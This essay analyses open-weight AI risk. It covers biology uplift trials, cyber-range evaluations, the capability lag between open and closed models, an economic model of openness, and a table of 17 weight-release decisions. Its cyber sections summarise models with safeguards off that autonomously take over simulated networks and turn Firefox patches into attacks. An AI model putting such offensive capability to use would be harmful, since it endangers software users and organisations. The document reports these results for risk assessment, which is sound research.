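RAND, an American research organisation, had teams plan a biological attack, some using a language model and the internet and others, as a baseline, using only the internet. According to Kapoor and colleagues, this study and another by Patwardhan and colleagues, both from 2024, found that language models did not significantly increase access to the information an attacker would need. They added that information might not be the main obstacle. Because the RAND teams only wrote plans, the experiment could not show whether they were able to carry them out.

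### Novices in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They worked alone on tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as the product. Nobody gave them a procedure or told them which materials to choose.

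The main measure was whether a participant completed three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). In the language-model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but this difference could plausibly have been due to chance. Participants with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

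So few people finished that the main result is weak evidence of safety. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% to succeed without models and 40.4% with them. They later calculated that, with the low success rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They would therefore find no significant difference 64% of the time if models doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if models had no effect. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely would lower the probability of a doubling only from 50% to 64 ÷ (64 + 95), or about 40%.

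Hong and colleagues got a more informative estimate by combining all the tasks. They estimated that models made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This range makes a very large effect unlikely but is consistent with a modest one. Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the study. Each had a representative on its advisory board, but neither controlled the design.

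The trial used the best models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with their safety filters off. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. All were closed models, but OpenAI had used o3 as its standard of comparison for gpt-oss, so the trial gives some support to the decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI could not have relied on the trial's results, because the last session took place 17 days after the release.

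Companies had been more cautious about their closed models. Bengio and colleagues report that several added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. The results of Hong and colleagues' trial do not show that this was a mistake, since the companies had to decide before anyone had run a trial like it. Almost eight months passed between the trial's first session and its publication, long enough for open-weight models to catch up with many of the models it tested.

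### Attacks on simulated networks

Hacking tests are faster and have produced more alarming results. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The network had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start.

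In September the security company Irregular had also found a large improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 39% for GPT-6 Astra on hard challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

All of these models are closed, so the results do not directly measure what models that an attacker can download are able to do. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested an open-weight model, GLM-5.3. When programmers repair a flaw in the Firefox browser, the repair can become public before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. This is direct evidence of a danger from published weights, but GLM-5.3 was already public when the paper appeared in late October.

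### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers often have good tests of a closed model before an equally capable open-weight one exists. They estimate when one will appear using the capability lag, the time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Recent estimates of this lag range from about two to ten months.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used an index combining many tests to estimate in October 2025 that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of three months. By May 2026 it put the average since January at four months. The lag in hacking is longer. In October 2026, Lee and Barry (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with closed models for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months, down from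 six to ten through most of 2025.

In December, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. This differs from Lee and Barry's estimate partly because Raschka used a general index and partly because K3.1 Pro was not yet public when they made theirs.

The measured lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, and the questions can also get into training text by accident. If this helps open-weight models more than closed ones, public tests understate the lag.

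The lag also changes from day to day. K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93 by 3 December because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. An estimate made on the day of a strong open-weight release will be lower than an average over the year.

Finally, researchers use different definitions of catching up. Raschka counts the days since a closed model first equalled or beat the open model's score. Suppose closed models score 100 in January and 120 in July, and an open model scores 101 in September. By this method the open model is two months behind, because no closed model had reached 101 before July. But the best closed model it has matched is eight months old, and nobody knows when an open model will reach 120.

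This difference can be large. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 only 71 days behind in July 2024, counting from the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4o. On a different set of tests, the research firm SemiAnalysis gives Llama 3.1 a score of 86 and GPT-4o 95.5. By its account, no open-weight model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek published V3 in December, seven months after GPT-4o's launch. Someone who wants to know when a skill will become available to everyone needs the second kind of estimate.

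It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts open-weight models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on the length of the tasks they can complete. It finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla campaigns for open software, and the average lag measured by Epoch AI increased slightly between 2025 and 2026.

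### From a closed model's test to a forecast

If open-weight models stay a steady distance behind closed ones, one can estimate when they will gain a skill by adding the lag to the date a closed model first showed it. Irregular measured GPT-6 Astra's improvement in September 2026. With a lag of three to seven months, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between December 2026 and April 2027. In March, Casper and colleagues used the same reasoning to conclude that open models could soon reach critical levels of risk. Closed developers had reported that their own models were approaching those levels, and open models were thought to be 6 to 12 months behind.

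Such a forecast assumes that sudden improvements spread as quickly as gradual ones. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps in hacking by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. That question was partly answered the same month, when K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and in September, when Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor, wrote that an open model with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived five months after it.

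Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, predicted in June that it would be impossible to keep such abilities from criminals. But a delay of several months is still useful if people fix their software in that time. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

The forecast also assumes that some developer will publish the next model without removing the dangerous skill. It would prove wrong if developers responded to it by withholding weights or filtering training data.

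Reversals are hard to explain because a developer's lag behind the leaders affects both the danger of publishing its weights and the revenue it would give up. A developer six months behind usually adds little risk by publishing, since more capable models are available, and gives up little revenue, since customers will pay more for the better models. A leading developer risks more harm and more revenue. Explanations based on risk and on competitive position therefore both predict that leaders will withhold their weights and followers will publish them. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires cases in which the evidence of danger and the developer's interests favored different decisions.

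### When publishing pays

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, use a mathematical model to work out when an AI developer gains from openness. Openness covers everything that makes an AI model easier to adapt, including documentation, tools and downloadable weights. In their setup, a company that builds an application, such as a programming assistant, buys access to a developer's AI model. A rival developer appears in the second period, and the company can stay or switch.

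Greater openness has two effects. It lets the customer build a better application in the first period, which brings in more users and more revenue for the developer. But the customer can also reuse some of the published material with the rival's model, so switching becomes cheaper. Against this, the customer gains experience with the first developer's model that is useless elsewhere. In the simplest version, the customer stays if

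k × Q ≥ η,

where Q is how much users use the application in the first period, η is openness, and k is how much each unit of use teaches the customer about that particular model.

The table shows the developer's best choice for three values of k, calculated with the prices and costs from one of Xu and colleagues' examples.

| k | Strategy | Price in first period | Openness, as a share of the maximum | Developer's profit |
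|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest: earn what it can now and let the customer leave | 2.5 | 100% | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | Defend: restrict openness to keep the customer | 2.5 | 22% | 7.9 |
| 0.25 | Dominate: charge little and rely on experience to keep the customer | 0.5 | 86% | 9.0 |

When experience matters little, the developer cannot keep the customer cheaply, so it might as well be fully open. Once the customer is worth keeping, the developer becomes much less open. When lock-in is stronger still, the developer can open up again. A firm could therefore close its models and later reopen them as its hold on customers grew, without learning anything about danger.

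Xu and colleagues cite Meta's closed Muse Spark and OpenAI's gpt-oss to show that openness varies, but do not treat either as proof of their theory. They assume competing models have similar capabilities, and they leave safety out. They also warn that firms may make the same choice for different reasons, so price and release policy are not enough to identify a firm's strategy.

Their assumption that a developer can publish everything and still charge a high fee is a bigger problem for applying the theory to weights. In practice, other companies can host published weights and undercut the developer. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, cites research finding that open-weight models cost 70% to 90% less to use than equally capable closed ones. Publishing a flagship therefore probably costs the developer more than the theory suggests, unless the licence makes hosting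 companies pay, as Moonshot's does for K3.

The theory still gives a reasonable prediction. A company should become less open when it has customers it can keep, and more open when it has few customers or is losing them. A company with nothing to sell loses no revenue by publishing.

### The cases side by side

The table applies both explanations to 17 decisions. "Risk" means that measurements or observations available at the time supported the change but the actor's competitive position did not. "Position" means that the actor's competitive position supported the change but the measurements or observations did not. Forecasts and arguments do not count as measurements. The two explanations predict different things in rows labeled "risk" or "position" and the same thing in rows labeled "both" or "neither."

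| Date | Decision | Direction | Stated reason | Risk evidence then available | Competitive position | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2019 | OpenAI withholds GPT-2 | Closing | Misuse | Staff's judgement of samples | Slightly ahead, nothing to sell | Neither |
| June 2019 | Leahy withholds his copy of GPT-2 | Closing | Trust between laboratories | Nothing new | Student with a weak model | Neither |
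| Nov 2019 | OpenAI publishes GPT-2 | Opening | No misuse seen, better detectors | Surveys, nine months of observation, a public copy | No product, lead gone | Both |
| June 2020 | OpenAI offers GPT-3 only through an API | Closing | Revenue, control of misuse | Little sign of GPT-2 misuse | Far ahead, first product | Position |
| 2021 | Leahy's EleutherAI publishes GPT-Neo and GPT-J | Opening | Safety research, others would build them | GPT-3 in use without catastrophe | Volunteers, nothing to sell | Both |
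| 2022 | Leahy's Conjecture keeps research private | Closing | Avoid speeding up AGI | Forecasts only | Start-up hoping to sell products | Position |
| Mar 2023 | OpenAI withholds GPT-4's design | Closing | Competition first, then safety | OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 | Leader with a valuable product | Both |
| Mid-2023 | Bengio opposes publishing very capable models | Closing | Catastrophic misuse | Rapid progress, but no measure of added harm | Academic, nothing to sell | Neither |
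| July 2023 | Meta publishes Llama 2 | Opening | Wider use and scrutiny (set out in 2024) | No known disaster from leaked LLaMA | Well behind, income from advertising | Both |
| Feb 2025 | Baidu promises to open Ernie 4.5 | Opening | Winning users | None on misuse | Losing attention to DeepSeek | Position |
| Mar 2025 | OpenAI promises an open-weight model | Opening | Demand from developers | Hostile-training test still to come | Chinese rivals attracting programmers | Position |
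| July 2025 | Moonshot publishes Kimi K2 | Opening | Trust and recruitment (from an investor, later) | None known | Losing ground to DeepSeek | Position |
| Apr 2026 | Meta keeps Muse Spark closed | Closing | Security and performance (given later) | Likely high risk before safeguards | New flagship, seeking business customers | Both |
| Aug 2026 | Z.ai delays GLM-5.3's weights | Closing, briefly | Danger of attacks | Its own tests of hacking | Known for publishing weights | Risk |
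| Aug 2026 | Alexander drops his opposition to open weights | Opening | Computing limits imitators, governments will react | No measure of added harm | Writer, nothing to sell | Neither |
| Oct 2026 | Meta publishes Muse Spark 1.2 | Opening | Balance of power | Previous version possibly high risk | No longer its best model | Position |
| Oct 2026 | Moonshot removes hacking data from K3.1 Pro | Closing, partly | Not extending hacking ability | Its own tests of hacking | Leading open-weight developer | Risk |

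Six decisions fit only the competitive explanation, and two fit only the risk explanation. In 2020, OpenAI had just spent nine months looking for misuse of GPT-2 and found little, yet it withheld GPT-3 once it had a product to sell. Baidu and Moonshot opened their models with no known new evidence about misuse. OpenAI promised an open-weight model in March 2025 and only afterwards tested how dangerous it could become. Meta published Muse Spark 1.2 although it had been unable to rule out that the previous version was high risk.

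The two decisions that fit only risk evidence date from the second half of 2026. Z.ai and Moonshot had both measured their own models' hacking skills before publishing. Moonshot gave up a score that would have beaten DeepSeek's, and Z.ai gave up the immediate publicity of an open release. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI takes Z.ai's delay as a sign that Chinese developers are managing the risks of open weights with more sophistication. The evidence changed the timing of Z.ai's release and the content of Moonshot's, but both companies still published. Similarly, safety concerns help explain why OpenAI delayed its 2025 release, but not why it promised one.

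OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 and the reversals by Leahy in 2019, Bengio in 2023 and Alexander in 2026 fit neither explanation. None of the four had a model to sell at the time, although OpenAI gained publicity and was about to seek investors. They changed position because of arguments about what later models might do or how other people would behave. A new estimate of when human-level AI will arrive is a legitimate reason to reconsider publishing weights, even if nobody has measured the harm from a particular model.

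The count depends heavily on whether such forecasts are evidence of risk. If they are, Bengio's and Alexander's changes fit the risk explanation, and the founding of Conjecture fits both explanations. Competitive position alone then explains five decisions, all by companies. Risk alone explains four, which are two decisions by individuals with nothing to sell and the limited steps by Z.ai and Moonshot.

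### What a count of famous cases can establish

Even the original result of six to two is weak statistical evidence. If each of the eight decisions were equally likely to follow risk evidence or competitive position, at least six would follow position about one time in seven. The decisions are also not independent, because Baidu, Moonshot and OpenAI were all responding to DeepSeek's success. If those three count as one case, the result is four to two, and a result at least that strong would occur by chance about a third of the time.

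Before 2025, developers also had little evidence of risk to act on. Kapoor and colleagues showed that few studies had measured how much risk open models added. The lack of earlier reversals based on risk evidence may therefore reflect the state of research more than developers' motives. It would be more worrying if companies ignored such evidence now that better tests are available.

Reversals are also unusual, so looking only at them may understate the influence of risk evidence. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists 18 important open-weight releases between February 2023 and August 2026. Only four of them, Llama 2, Kimi K2, gpt-oss and GLM-5.3, appear in the table, because most of the others continued an existing policy. The table also leaves out companies that never published their main models. If a test persuaded Anthropic to keep withholding weights, for example, the evidence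 would have affected its decision without causing a reversal.

The evidence about motives comes mainly from public statements, and several actors explained a decision only months later. A company might cite safety because it sounds better than profit, or might not disclose an alarming test result. Few of the actors gave an explanation as unflattering as Sutskever's for GPT-4.

The evidence would be much stronger if a company had published its best-selling model because tests showed it was safe, or permanently withheld a model it would have profited from publishing because tests showed it was dangerous. The table contains no case of either. Z.ai came closest to the second, but the weights of GLM-5.3 were public within seven weeks.
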